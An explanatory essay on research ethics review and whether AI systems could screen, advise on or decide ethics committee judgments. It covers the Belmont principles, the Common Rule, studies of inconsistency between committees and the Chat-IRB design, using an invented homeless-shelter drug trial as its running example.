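# Can AI Systems Take Over Ethical Judgments in Research?

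## How ethical judgments in research are made today

In research ethics review, a committee examines a study on human beings before the study starts. The committee is called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States and a research ethics committee (REC) in many other countries. Its members read the protocol, which sets out what the study will do, to whom, and with what safeguards. They can approve it, demand changes or turn it down. *Chat-IRB?* (Porsdam Mann, Seah and colleagues, 2025) describes the committee's main job as making sure that a study complies with the law, has a sound scientific design and is ethically acceptable. AI systems can now read a protocol and write a fluent opinion on all three points, which raises the question of how much of the committee's work, and of the researcher's own, they could take over.

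### Why ethics committees exist

After the Second World War, the Nuremberg trials of doctors who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners led to the Nuremberg Code, the model for many later sets of rules. In the United States, researchers in the Tuskegee study watched syphilis run its course in poor black men in rural Alabama and withheld effective treatment long after it had become generally available. In 1974 a federal law set up a national commission to work out which ethical principles should govern research on people. Its eleven members included physicians, lawyers and professors of ethics. Their Belmont Report came out in 1979, and the US Department of Health and Human Services publishes the full text on its page *Read the Belmont Report*.

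The commission settled on three principles: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Respect for persons means treating people as able to decide for themselves and protecting those who are less able to. This principle requires informed consent, which the commission divided into information, comprehension and voluntariness. Consent is not voluntary if it is obtained through coercion (a threat of harm meant to make someone comply) or undue influence (an excessive or improper reward offered for the same purpose). An offer that most people could easily refuse may unduly influence someone especially vulnerable, and the commission thought it impossible to state precisely where fair persuasion ends and undue influence begins. Respecting people's choices can also conflict with protecting them. Prisoners should be as free as anyone to volunteer for research, but prison conditions may pressure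 them into studies they would otherwise refuse.

The commission defined beneficence as an obligation to do no harm, and to maximize possible benefits and minimize possible harms. Finding out what harms people may expose someone to harm, so a committee has to decide when a risk is worth taking. The commission wanted committees to do this systematically, by gathering the evidence and considering alternatives, but it expected quantitative techniques to be available only rarely.

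Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who receives its benefits. In the nineteenth century, the subjects were mostly poor patients on hospital wards, while the improved care went mainly to private patients. Committees should therefore ask whether researchers have chosen a group because its members are easy to find or manipulate, rather than because the research problem calls for them.

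The commission did not intend the rules and principles to be applied like a formula. It observed that rules conflict and are often hard to interpret. It offered the principles as a basis for criticising and interpreting the rules, but conceded that the principles would also leave some cases in dispute.

### What a committee must find before it approves a study

The Common Rule is the regulation that US federal agencies share for research they conduct, support or regulate. Its approval criteria are in 45 CFR 46.111, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR, *Protection of Human Subjects*, 2017). A study must meet every criterion that applies to it, so an important research question cannot make up for a poor consent process.

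Nearly all of the regulation's criteria have one part that a careful reader can check against the file and another that requires judgment. The regulation does not sort the criteria by how a reviewer could verify them.

| Criterion | What a reader can check in the file | What someone has to weigh |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal exposure to risk | Does the protocol describe each procedure, and use tests that patients would have anyway? | Could a safer design answer the same question? |
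| Risks reasonable in relation to benefits | Does it name the risks and the expected benefits? | Is the knowledge worth the risk? |
| Equitable selection of participants | Does it state who can join and where recruitment happens? | Should these people carry this burden? |
| Informed consent | Does the consent form contain the required elements? | Will these people understand it, and are they free to refuse? |
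| Documentation of consent | Is there a place to sign, or a request for a waiver? | Does the study merit a waiver, if the team wants one? |
| Safety monitoring, when appropriate | Is there a plan, with a schedule and a responsible person? | Would the plan catch harm in time? |
| Privacy, when appropriate | Does the protocol explain storage and access? | Is that enough, given what a leak would cost these people? |
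| Extra safeguards for vulnerable participants | Does the protocol contain any? | Who counts as vulnerable here, and do the safeguards help? |

Reviewing consent information involves both routine checks and judgment. The Common Rule lists nine basic elements for the information that participants receive, two of which apply only to certain studies, and a clerk with a checklist could confirm that all the required ones are there. But the information must also help people understand why they might or might not want to take part, rather than just give them "lists of isolated facts", and a checklist can't be used to assess that.

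Under the regulation, members should count only the risks that the research adds, not the risks of therapies that participants would receive anyway. They should also ignore the long-range effects of applying the findings, such as effects on public policy.

Drug trials usually also fall under a parallel rule of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The University of Pennsylvania's *Criteria for IRB Approval of Research* (2023) presents the two sets of criteria together. The FDA text, reproduced in FindLaw's *Criteria for IRB approval of research*, also lists economically disadvantaged people among those who may need additional safeguards.

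### An invented trial in homeless shelters

Suppose a research team submits a protocol to an ethics committee for a 12-week trial comparing an antidepressant with a placebo, an inert pill that looks the same. The team will recruit 200 adults through homeless shelters and pay each of them $400. The committee must make at least five judgments.

One question is whether a placebo is acceptable at all. Effective antidepressants already exist, so some participants may spend 12 weeks without a treatment that could have helped them. But many depressed people improve on a placebo, and a trial without one may fail to show whether the drug does anything. The instruction to count only the risks that the research adds makes the question harder because it doesn't say what to compare those risks with. A placebo leaves many shelter residents little worse off than the care they would otherwise get, which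 may be none, but it may mean three months of depression that a housed patient with a doctor would avoid. Using the shelter residents' ordinary care as the baseline has the ugly consequence that researchers owe less to groups whose care is worse.

Participants may also become suicidal during the trial, whichever pill they take. The committee has to judge how often staff should ask about suicidal thoughts, which answers should trigger help, and how to reach a participant who has no fixed address and perhaps no phone.

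The $400 payment comes to about $33 a week, which is modest pay for clinic visits but a large sum for someone with no income. It could lead people to hide a medical condition that would exclude them, or to stay in the study when they want to leave, especially if they are paid only at the end. But paying shelter residents less than other volunteers for the same trouble would hardly be fair.

The Common Rule partly settles the question of vulnerability by listing economically disadvantaged people among those who may be vulnerable to coercion or undue influence. The committee still has to decide which safeguards would help. If shelter staff recruit participants, a resident may believe that getting a bed for the night depends on saying yes, so the research team might send a recruiter who has no control over the beds. But if the committee treated every homeless adult as incapable of choosing,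 it would violate the principle of respect for persons, which requires respecting people's autonomy as well as protecting those whose autonomy is limited.

The last consideration is fair selection. Housed people also get depressed, so the team needs a reason to recruit in shelters. Wanting to know how the drug works for people living there is a good one. If the team chooses shelters only because they are a quick way to find 200 volunteers, it is doing what the Belmont commission warned against. Fairness also depends on whether shelter residents could ever get the drug afterwards.

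The answers affect one another. For example, excluding anyone with recent suicidal thoughts would make the trial safer but its results less useful for many people who live in shelters.

### Who reviews a study, and how closely

The Common Rule provides for lighter review of lower-risk studies. Exempt research includes ordinary classroom studies, many surveys and interviews, and much reuse of existing data. Despite the name, some exempt categories still need a limited committee review of privacy. The University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences tells its researchers in *Revised Common Rule to Bring Welcome Changes to Exempt Status Research Categories* that exempt studies there remain under some committee oversight.

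Expedited review covers minor changes to approved studies, and research that is on a government list and involves no more than minimal risk. The board's chair, or one or more experienced members, can do the review without a meeting. They may approve a study, but only the full board can reject one.

Full-board review requires a meeting attended by a majority of the members, including at least one whose main concerns are not scientific. To be approved, a study needs the votes of a majority of those present. A board that refuses a study must give its reasons in writing and let the researcher respond. The shelter trial would go to the full board.

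Even sorting studies by risk takes judgment. A study is minimal risk if the harm or discomfort it may cause is no more likely or severe than what people ordinarily encounter in daily life or routine examinations. The definition doesn't specify whose daily life counts. Nights in a shelter can be dangerous, so a committee that used them as its standard could call a study low-risk for homeless people even if it would call the same study risky for anyone else.

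A committee must have at least five members of varying backgrounds, including at least one scientist, one non-scientist, and one person with no other tie to the institution. Members with a conflicting interest in a study may supply information but take no other part in reviewing it. The regulation also calls for diversity of race, gender and culture, and for sensitivity to community attitudes. A committee that regularly reviews research on vulnerable groups should consider including someone who has worked with them, which here might mean a former shelter manager. Outside experts may assist but may not vote. Committees that meet all these requirements can still reach different verdicts on similar protocols.

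Parts of this may change. HHS's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* includes a possible revision of the Common Rule that would exempt more low-risk research and allow more flexible review of trivial protocol changes. The *2026 Unified Regulatory Agenda Summary* (2026) from APLU, an association of public universities, lists the revision at the proposed-rule stage. In September, Gill's (2026) hostile account of the plan, *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects*, reported that HHS had not yet published the text and also meant to redefine undue influence, which would bear directly on the $400.

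### What researchers judge once a study is running

An ethics committee approves a document describing the planned research. Its members have the authority to observe the consent process and the research itself, but the researcher is the one who is present day to day.

Researchers' judgments begin with consent. The Belmont commission made investigators responsible for finding out whether each participant understands the study, and this duty grows with the seriousness of the risk. During the shelter trial, a nurse may notice that a man who scores normally on the weekly questionnaire has stopped washing and no longer looks up when she speaks. If the protocol sets no threshold for such changes, she has to decide whether to ask him more questions, call a psychiatrist or take him off the study drug.

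Participants may leave a study at any time, and researchers may sometimes end their participation without their agreement. Researchers normally need the committee's approval before changing an approved study, but they may act at once to remove an apparent immediate hazard.

Harm also has to be reported, which requires someone to recognise it as reportable. Institutions need procedures for promptly telling the committee and the authorities about unanticipated problems that put people at risk. If a participant overdoses in week six, the cause might be the drug, the untreated depression or something that happened at the shelter. The committee can suspend a study after unexpected serious harm, but it depends heavily on the researcher to tell it about that harm.

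### Three meanings of bias

People in this field use the word bias for three different problems, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

Bias can mean an unfair choice of participants, as when a team recruits in shelters only because it is convenient. The Belmont commission pointed out that social patterns can place the burdens of research on the same groups even when every investigator and committee takes care to choose participants fairly.

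It can also mean prejudice in the reviewers. A committee member might assume that homeless people cannot keep to a medication schedule, and vote against the trial for that reason. AI systems can have a similar fault. *Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review* (Hosseini, Eisenman and colleagues, 2026) warns that limited or skewed training data can give them inappropriate cultural assumptions, which could lead to discrimination against some participants.

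To a statistician, bias is a systematic error in a study's method. If the people who do worst on the antidepressant leave the shelter and drop out of the data, the drug will look more effective than it is. A team could prevent every such error and still have no good reason to recruit in shelters.

### Screening, advice and decision

Most proposals to use AI in ethics review rely on language models such as ChatGPT and Claude, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text. They respond to instructions by predicting one token (a short word or a piece of one) at a time, and newer models also work through a problem in steps before they answer. Developers can make an application-specific model for ethics review by training a language model further on past cases, letting it look up documents such as local policies, or giving it detailed instructions.

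A committee could delegate work to such a model to three degrees: screening, advice, and decision. In screening, the AI checks a file for gaps. It might find that the payment is $400 in the shelter protocol but $300 in the consent form, or that nobody is responsible for suicide monitoring. In advice, the AI gives an ethical assessment, and committee members then decide for themselves. It might say that a lump sum in week 12 would put pressure on people who want to quit, and that the team should pay per visit instead. In decision, the AI determines whether the trial goes ahead. Porsdam Mann and colleagues propose using AI for screening and advice while leaving final decisions to people. Hosseini and colleagues also insist that a human make the final decision.

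Researchers can also delegate their side of the work to an AI agent, a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, such as running a study, with little or no human input between steps. If an agent ran the shelter trial, it might be responsible for noticing the man who had stopped washing.

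## The case for letting AI apply ethical rules

People who want AI to take on more of ethics review usually begin with how human committees perform. Several research teams have sent the same protocol to many committees and found that the replies often disagreed.

### One protocol, many committees

Doctors disagree about whether to stop feeding premature babies milk during a blood transfusion. Some fear that feeding raises the risk of a gut disease that kills about a third of the babies who get it, while others think stopping is more dangerous. *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial* (Gale, Hyde and Modi, 2016) describes a planned trial that would randomly assign babies to one practice or the other. Parents would get an information sheet, and their baby would join the trial unless they objected. The researchers sent the same application to 12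 UK research ethics committees, whose members did not know that other committees had it.

Nine committees approved the trial after an exchange of letters. Three refused, all because of the opt-out consent. One wrote that opt-out consent "is not a concept that the Committee recognises", while another accepted that it could be justified in some studies, but not in this one.

In the UK, a single committee normally reviews a study run at many hospitals, so nobody would have noticed the disagreement in an ordinary review. The choice of committee would have determined whether parents across the country had to say yes before their baby joined. The 12 may not be typical, since only 27 of the 88 committees invited to the exercise agreed to take part.

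In *Consistency in Research Ethics Committee decision-making*, Angell, Sutton and colleagues used more protocols and fewer committees. Over a year, three committees in one English region reviewed the same 18 applications. One committee's letter went to the applicant, and the other two received the application as a dummy among their ordinary work. All three gave the same decision on 11 applications and split on seven. For one study, one committee refused approval, another requested changes, and the third ruled that the study fell outside its remit.

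Committees also differ in what they worry about. The Health Research Authority, which runs the committees of England's health service, sometimes asks a group of them to review the same study as an exercise. Trace and Kolstoe (2017), in *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review*, analysed the minutes of two such exercises. In one, 15 committees reviewed a trial of Chinese herbal medicine for recurrent urinary infections. Nine asked for changes or more information, and six rejected it. Their minutes covered 130 themes, only eight of which came up in more than half the committees. In the other, 20 committees reviewed a study of a sleeping box for newborns who share a bed with their parents, and five rejected it. Some committees reached different verdicts after discussions that looked similar in the minutes, and the minutes did not show why. However, the committees could not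 question the researchers, and Trace and Kolstoe think some verdicts would have changed if they had.

Green, Lowery and colleagues (2006) submitted an observational study for ethics review at 43 clinics run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They had designed it to qualify for expedited review. Ten sites granted this, 31 sent the study to the full board, one exempted it although it did not qualify, and one rejected it as too risky. Twelve sites asked for provisions that would have directly increased the risk to participants, and two of them insisted. The boards reached different decisions, and some of those decisions were wrong, at least in the investigators' view.

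Green's team and Gale's both reported on reviews of their own studies. Angell and colleagues complained that most earlier British evidence came from investigators writing after a frustrating experience. That is a reason to give their small study more weight than its size alone would justify.

### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Two committees that approve nearly everything will agree most of the time even if neither reads the protocols. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement that chance alone would produce:

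kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. Take two imaginary committees that each review the same 100 protocols:

| | Committee B approves | Committee B refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee A approves | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Committee A refuses | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

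The two committees agree on 80 of the 100 protocols, so the observed agreement is 0.80. If each had handed out its 80 approvals at random, both would have approved 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64 of the protocols and both would have refused 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04. Chance agreement is therefore 0.68, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. Despite agreeing on 80% of protocols, the committees achieve only three-eighths of the possible improvement over chance, and 20 research teams would get a different decision from the other committee.

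Kappa also depends on how often committees approve. If each had approved 50 protocols and they had still agreed on 80, chance agreement would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.60.

Angell and colleagues calculated a kappa of 0.286 for their three committees and called this "slight" agreement. Their list of decisions implies that any two of the committees agreed about 76% of the time, compared with roughly 66% by chance. The kappa estimate is very imprecise because there were only 18 applications. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.06, slightly worse than chance, to 0.73, which would be good agreement.

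### Delay, cost and forgotten decisions

Review times vary as much as verdicts do. Indiana University compares its board with 2022 medians from the Association for the Accreditation of Human Research Protection Programs (AAHRPP): 42 days from submission to approval for full-board review, 18 for expedited review, and 10 for a ruling that a study is exempt. Mount Sinai's *Q3 July to September 2025 Quarterly Report* (2025) gives medians of 60 days for full-board review and 36 for expedited. At the sites in Green's study, the median was 286 days and the slowest took 798. About three-quarters of those sites sent the application back at least once, mostly over the wording of the consent document, and only 12% required any change of procedure or substance.

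The Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants researchers to be free to choose their review board, found a worse case. A rare-disease study that used only stored samples waited 2.5 years for approval. When the institute described the protocol to an independent board, the board thought the study would almost certainly be exempt and estimated that a decision would take about seven days and cost $1,105.

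An IRB's annual budget ranges from $294,916 to $2,517,398, depending on its staff and number of active studies, according to a 2023 AAHRPP report cited by Hosseini and colleagues. One leading American academic center told them it spent around $4.5 million in 2024. These budgets exclude researchers' time. Green's team spent about 4,680 staff hours on approvals alone, or about 109 hours per site.

AI could recover only part of this. Porsdam Mann and colleagues blame the delays on overworked offices, but also on incomplete applications and slow replies from researchers. A program could catch a missing document within seconds of submission, but the review would still have to wait for the researcher to send it. Hosseini and colleagues add that an institution running a model on its own servers to keep protocols confidential would need computing power and technical staff, which might use up the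 savings.

A judge can look up how other courts ruled on a similar case, but ethics committees lack a searchable database of past decisions. Porsdam Mann and colleagues count this among the causes of the committees' inconsistency, and Gale and colleagues asked the Health Research Authority to create such a database. A committee considering the $400 payment in the shelter trial cannot easily find out what it decided the last time someone proposed to pay homeless participants, let alone what a committee in the next city decided. A language model could find the closest precedents if someone had recorded the decisions and the reasons for them. But Trace and Kolstoe found that the quality of minutes varied even where committees had a common template.

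### The argument from consistency

Put in steps, the argument for delegation goes like this:

1. Like cases deserve like treatment. Participants who face the same risk should get the same protection, and researchers with the same design should get the same answer.
2. Ethics committees often fail to provide this.
3. A fixed AI system would apply one standard to every protocol, and people could test it and correct it.
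4. Delegating judgments to such a system could therefore be fairer to participants and to researchers.

The third step is the most important. Suppose a hospital wanted to know whether its AI reviewer was fair to homeless people. It could submit the shelter protocol 500 times, changing one detail each time, such as the payment, the city, the name of the applicant's university, or whether the participants were homeless people or students. If the verdict changed with the name of the university, the developers would have found a fault, and after fixing it they could run all 500 versions again. No committee would agree to review so many versions, and its members would remember the earlier ones. Gale's team needed the help of a national authority to test 12 committees on one protocol.

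This assumes that the system is fixed, but a language model may answer the same request differently each time or change its answer when someone rewords the question, and its supplier may replace it. Porsdam Mann and colleagues list consistency and reproducibility among the known problems of these systems. An institution would have to freeze the version, settings and instructions, then check that similar cases get similar verdicts. Step 3 also requires the verdicts to be good, which only tests against real protocols could show.

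### How much its advocates would delegate

The most ambitious programme predates language models. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, worked on giving machines explicit ethical principles to act on, which they called machine ethics. *MedEthEx* describes an early prototype that advised health care workers. It started from the duties in a standard medical ethics textbook by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, such as respecting a patient's choices and doing the patient good. Each duty holds unless a weightier one overrides it. When a patient refuses a treatment that would help, these two duties conflict, and a list of duties does not settle which takes priority.

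MedEthEx used machine learning to fill that gap. It took cases of one type of dilemma, worked out a principle for deciding between the duties, and applied that principle to new cases of the same type. Philosophy Now's *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, also by the Andersons, traces the approach to the philosopher John Rawls. In Rawls's method, people generalise a principle from their judgments about particular cases, test it on further cases, and repeat until it fits their judgments.

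MedEthEx gave only advice, but the Andersons' programme extended to decisions. Anderson and Anderson (2007), in *Machine Ethics*, report that a machine can learn an ethical principle from examples of correct judgments and then use it to guide its own behaviour, "at least in a limited domain". People would supply the examples. In ethics review, such a system might learn from 50 past rulings on payment how to weigh the amount against the participants' income and the risk, and then rule on the $400. The shelter trial would need several such principles, for placebos, suicide monitoring and recruitment, and a way to combine them, because the answer to one question changes the answers to the others.

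Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, would hand over less to AI. Their model is the philosopher Roderick Firth's ideal observer, an imaginary judge who knows every non-moral fact, can hold them all in mind at once, and is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent. People fall well short of this. Giubilini and Savulescu's examples include the plague outbreaks in Zaire and India in the 1990s, which led to military quarantines, while HIV, tuberculosis and malaria did more harm but led to no such measures.

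Their artificial adviser would ask about the user's moral principles, gather the relevant facts, recommend the option that best fits those principles, and perhaps rank the others. The user would choose the principles and make the decision. All the advice would take the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this".

An adviser of this kind makes each person's own judgments consistent, but people can still disagree with one another. If Gale's 12 committees had each consulted one and entered their own views on consent, nine could still have approved the trial and three refused it. To get a single answer, some authority would have to choose the principles and their weights for everyone. That goes further than Giubilini and Savulescu do, and it assumes that someone can write the weights down.

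Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, come closer to a shared standard. They propose building human morality into an AI system, using both programmed principles and learning from human judgments, to counter ignorance, confusion and bias. Their test case is allocating kidneys for transplant, where many patients compete for the same organs.

None of these proposals would let software approve a study on human beings. Anyone arguing for full delegation has to combine the Andersons' machine, which acts on learned principles, with the evidence against committees. They then have to extend the result from one narrow type of dilemma to a whole protocol.

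### Consistent and wrong

Consistency is worth having only if the verdicts are reasonably good. A system that approved every protocol, or refused every one, would treat like cases alike. A high kappa is no evidence that the verdicts are good, since two committees with the same prejudice will agree. In Green's study, 12 of the 43 sites asked for provisions that increased participants' risk. If all 43 had relied on one system that had learned to ask for the same provisions, they would have been consistent, but participants would have been worse off.

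Testing for validity requires a set of right answers, and so does the Andersons' method, which learns from judgments that someone has already labelled as correct. On opt-out consent the committees split nine to three, and it isn't obvious that the majority's answer should be labelled as correct. Gale and colleagues think the three were mistaken, but they had designed the trial.

A defender can reply that committees have no set of correct answers to check their decisions against either, and that consistent errors are easier to find than scattered ones. If a system misreads the rule on consent the same way every time, an auditor reviewing its refusals will notice. The right answer is also known on many points. At 23 of Green's sites, the board demanded sections in the consent form that did not apply to the study. A system that prevented this would save time without anyone having to settle a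 moral question first. The consistency argument is strongest for this kind of work, which is mostly screening, and weakens as the questions become more like the one about opt-out consent.

### Differences worth keeping

Some variation between committees is justified. A plan for dealing with suicidal participants may be adequate at a shelter next to a psychiatric clinic but reckless at a shelter two hours from the nearest psychiatrist. Porsdam Mann and colleagues observe that participants' culture, education and economic circumstances can affect which risks are acceptable and how researchers should ask for consent, which is one reason institutions have their own boards.

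This is not an objection to treating like cases alike, because the two shelters differ. A good system would use the local facts to reach a different verdict for each. Local conditions also can't explain much of the variation that researchers have measured, because Angell's three committees served one region and Gale's 12 were judging a trial meant for the whole country. But someone has to give the system the local facts. A committee member who used to manage a shelter may know that residents avoid the clinic because of its security guard, which no protocol will mention.

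Committees may also differ because their members hold different moral views. Angell and colleagues think these disagreements may be unavoidable or even desirable, but that those caused by carelessness, irrationality or conflicts of interest should be removed if possible. Trace and Kolstoe believe some inconsistency is probably inevitable, and that ethics review "cannot be reduced to an algorithm". Even Gale and colleagues, who had good reason to want uniform rules, thought a case-by-case approach to the limits of opt-out consent might work better than rigid guidance from above.

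A defender of AI can reply that the 12 committees were not having a debate, since none of them heard what the others thought, and an ordinary applicant would have met only one of them. A system with written principles would give people something to read and object to. That is a fair point, but a published guideline would do the same without AI, and there is demand for one. In the survey *Ethics review of multi-centre trials in India*, 86% of researchers and 89% of committee members believed that new guidelines could improve decisions.

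Guidelines have not always been enough to make ethics decisions consistent. *Methodological challenges in European ethics approvals for a genetic epidemiology study* describes how committees in many countries reviewed one sepsis study. Italy and Israel both had national guidance, but local institutions interpreted it differently, and only some of the centres that wanted to take part got approval.

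Another remedy is to have fewer reviews. Since 2018 the US National Institutes of Health has required a single board for the multi-site studies it funds. The Institute for Progress cites a trial of flu vaccines in which sites that accepted a central board's review got approval in 81 days on average, compared with 121 days at other sites. A single board removes disagreement between the sites of one study, but it doesn't ensure that similar studies reviewed by different boards get similar answers. AI might still help with that problem.

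### One model used everywhere

If many committees relied on the same model, they would also share its mistakes. If each of 60 committees has a 1 in 20 chance of missing a particular kind of hidden risk, on average three will miss it and 57 will catch it. If all 60 instead use the same model, with a 1 in 20 chance of having that blind spot, the average number of failures is still three, but there is a 95% chance that no committee fails and a 5% chance that all 60 do. If they all fail, there is no dissenting committee to alert anyone. Researchers would also learn which wording gets past the model, and the same wording would work with every committee that uses it.

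Porsdam Mann and colleagues' proposal offers a partial answer, because each institution would adapt a model to its own policies and past decisions. The adapted versions could still share faults if they were built on the same underlying language model. Defenders can add that once someone finds a shared error, one correction reaches all 60 committees, whereas retraining 60 groups of people takes years. They can also say that a second committee seldom checks the first one's decision even now, since a British study at many hospitals already gets only one review. However, different studies go to different committees, so one committee's blind spot affects only the studies it reviews.

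An institution could also run two models from different developers and send every protocol they disagreed on to the committee's human members. This would help only to the extent that the models did not make the same mistakes. It would also bring back some of the disagreement that the consistency argument was meant to remove, although the committee would at least know about it.

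## Designs in which AI advises and people decide

Chat-IRB, proposed by Porsdam Mann and colleagues, is the most detailed published plan for combining a language model with a human committee. The model would screen and advise, and people would make every final decision. The paper describes the design but reports no test results.

### Building a model for one committee

The plan has six steps:

1. Collect the committee's records, including protocols, consent forms, questions to researchers, decision letters and minutes, along with policies, laws and literature on research ethics.
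2. Choose an existing language model as the base, considering its performance, its data security and the institution's computing equipment.
3. Train it further in two stages, first on rules and literature about ethics review in general, then on the institution's own procedures and past decisions.
4. Connect it to a searchable store of policies, guidelines and earlier rulings.
5. Validate it before use. Evaluators would set it standard tasks and compare its recommendations with human decisions on similar cases. Staff, committee members and lawyers would judge its reasoning and fairness.
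6. Audit it regularly after that, by comparing its output with the committee's final decisions. Where members departed from its advice, their corrections would become material for more training.

The first step, getting permission to use data, can be slow. When EthiXPERT, a South African organisation, built an AI model for ethics committees in Africa, it had to ask each committee for permission, even though it only wanted to run the model over the data and not take the data away. Data protection policies also varied from country to country. EthiXPERT's chief executive describes the problem in Kombe (2025), *Rewriting the ethical review rule book using artificial intelligence*.

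The last two steps rely heavily on the committee's own decisions as the standard, so a model that matched the committee perfectly would also repeat its mistakes. Members would also make their decisions after reading the model's report, which weakens the audits. If they accepted a bad recommendation, the audit would count this as agreement, and the next round of training would reinforce the error. A committee could guard against this by having some members judge a sample of protocols before reading the model's report.

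### How further training and retrieval work

A language model contains billions of numbers, called weights, which determine how probable it makes each possible next token. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on examples from one field, such as a research protocol followed by an ethics committee's letter about it. A program compares the model's predictions with the words of the real letter and slightly adjusts some of the weights to make those words more probable. After many examples, the model's comments on a new protocol will tend to resemble the committee's letters in wording and in the concerns they cover.

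The weights do not store the letters as separate records, so the model may describe a ruling that the committee never made. Nobody can inspect the weights to find which past case a sentence is based on. When a policy changes, the model may also keep repeating the old version until someone retrains it.

Retrieval-augmented generation deals with some of this by finding relevant text for the model to use. A program splits the documents into passages and converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. It converts a member's question in the same way, finds the passages with the closest lists, and adds their text to the model's input. The model can then draw on those passages in its answer, and members can read them too. If a policy changes, staff replace the document.

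A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For lists scaled to a length of 1, the program multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds up the results. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but an invented example with two is enough to show the method. Suppose a question about paying shelter residents has the embedding (0.8, 0.6), an old ruling on payment has (0.6, 0.8), and an old ruling on blood storage has (0.6, −0.8):

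- question and payment ruling: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96
- question and blood storage ruling: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × (−0.8) = 0

The program would retrieve the payment ruling, but that ruling might concern medical students, who would be much less tempted by $400. A ruling about free meals for refugees could be a better guide to the shelter trial but score lower because it doesn't mention money. The program finds cases about similar subjects, and someone still has to decide whether they are alike in the ways that matter morally.

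Porsdam Mann and colleagues would combine both methods with standing instructions, such as to always find support in the stored documents. They would also remind users in the output that the risk of invented content is never zero.

### The shelter trial, from submission to vote

Chat-IRB would have four uses, beginning with pre-review screening. When the team submits the shelter protocol, the system might find that the consent form lists no contact for injuries or uses the term "double-blind" without explaining it. Researchers could run the same check on a draft. The system would also recommend exempt, expedited or full-board review.

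Screening becomes advice when the system recommends a level of review. Anyone can confirm from the file that a contact is missing, but choosing a level of review can require a judgment about risk. The shelter trial clearly belongs before the full board. A series of interviews about sleeping rough could qualify for expedited review or need full review, depending on whose daily life sets the standard for minimal risk. If the system recommended expedited review and staff agreed without looking closely, the full board might never discuss the study. The proposal also counts flagging "potential ethical concerns" as screening. A program can flag the word "homeless" mechanically, but warning that shelter staff shouldn't recruit residents because they have too much power over them is an ethical assessment.

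The second use is a preliminary report for the members, which would summarise the study, list relevant guidelines and precedents, and tentatively assess risks and benefits. That assessment could conceal a moral choice, such as whether to compare the placebo with the shelter residents' ordinary care or with proper treatment. Members could easily miss the choice unless the report stated which comparison it used.

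Next, the system would check the committee's decisions for consistency. Suppose members wanted to cut the payment from $400 to $150. The system might find that the committee had let another team pay housed volunteers $400 for a similar trial, and members would have to explain the difference or reconsider. The system would also compare documents, so if the funder had approved a version of the protocol that recruited patients at clinics, the committee could ask why the team had switched to recruiting at shelters.

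A past decision may have been wrong. Joel Seah, who co-wrote the proposal with Porsdam Mann and others, said in an interview about it that he preferred "decision summary" to "precedent", because committees should be free to depart from earlier decisions for good reasons. He proposed that committees audit their stored decisions for bias and label any biased ones they keep. He also suggested a national database of anonymised summaries, which could help committees agree on a reasonable standard of protection.

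The fourth use is support during deliberation. A member might ask how often participants in similar trials became suicidal, and the system would search the literature and the institution's records and answer with references. If the member asked whether a $400 payment amounts to undue influence, the system's answer would be a moral judgment.

Seah places the boundary later than the shelter example suggests. He counts screening and summaries as simple uses, and says consistency checks and decision support begin to enter the zone of "AI for moral deliberation". But a summary also affects the verdict if it leaves out the one sentence that would have worried a member. Seah also asks whether a committee with little expertise in ethics should defer to some degree to a model that has proved accurate. He took up this question in a conference talk, *Should RECs Defer to GenAI in Rendering Ethical Judgements?*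 (Seah, 2025). The more a committee defers, the closer it comes to letting AI decide, even if its members still vote.

### Limits that the designers acknowledge

Porsdam Mann and colleagues expect the model to be useful in different ways for biomedical and social research. The risks of an operation or a drug are often measurable. The risk that an interview will damage someone's reputation, or that an online focus group will expose private information, is more subjective, and committees will judge it differently. Chat-IRB might therefore make one committee more consistent over time without making committees agree.

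Training a model on each committee's past rulings limits how much the design can reduce inconsistency between committees. Such models might have reproduced the split over opt-out consent that Gale and colleagues found. The proposal also allows a model for a central board, which would avoid this problem but have less information about local conditions.

In social research, the model could still suggest practical protections, such as meeting participants where nobody will see them with the researcher, or giving out contact details in a form that relatives will not connect with research.

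Members also need to be able to question the advice. For this, the proposal relies on retrieval, which shows them which documents the model drew on, and on newer models' ability to display their intermediate reasoning. In the interview, Seah was more cautious about displayed reasoning. He does not think committees should treat it as a cure-all until they have validated tools built for ethics review, and he doubts that every committee has the expertise to evaluate it.

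Porsdam Mann and colleagues acknowledge that members may rely too heavily on the model and that its training data could preserve past blind spots. They answer the objection that software lacks empathy by saying that the model would train on decisions in which people had used empathy. They call for pilot studies to find out whether the design is feasible and what effect it has.

### Helping researchers before they submit

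A tool can also advise researchers without taking part in the committee's work. *EthicAlly* (Grohmann, 2025) describes a prototype for the social sciences and humanities, developed at the Ludwig Boltzmann Gesellschaft, an Austrian research organisation. Austrian law regulates ethics review in biomedicine but not in social science, so some researchers have no committee to turn to.

A researcher enters a proposal, a field and a country on a website, which sends them to a language model with detailed instructions. After 30 to 60 seconds, the website returns a report with suggested changes and a risk score from 1 to 5. The model had no extra training and no store of past decisions. The 2025 version used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which also wrote the first draft of its own instructions. The instructions cover general principles such as consent, as well as matters that arise in fieldwork, such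 as whether participants would rather be credited than anonymous.

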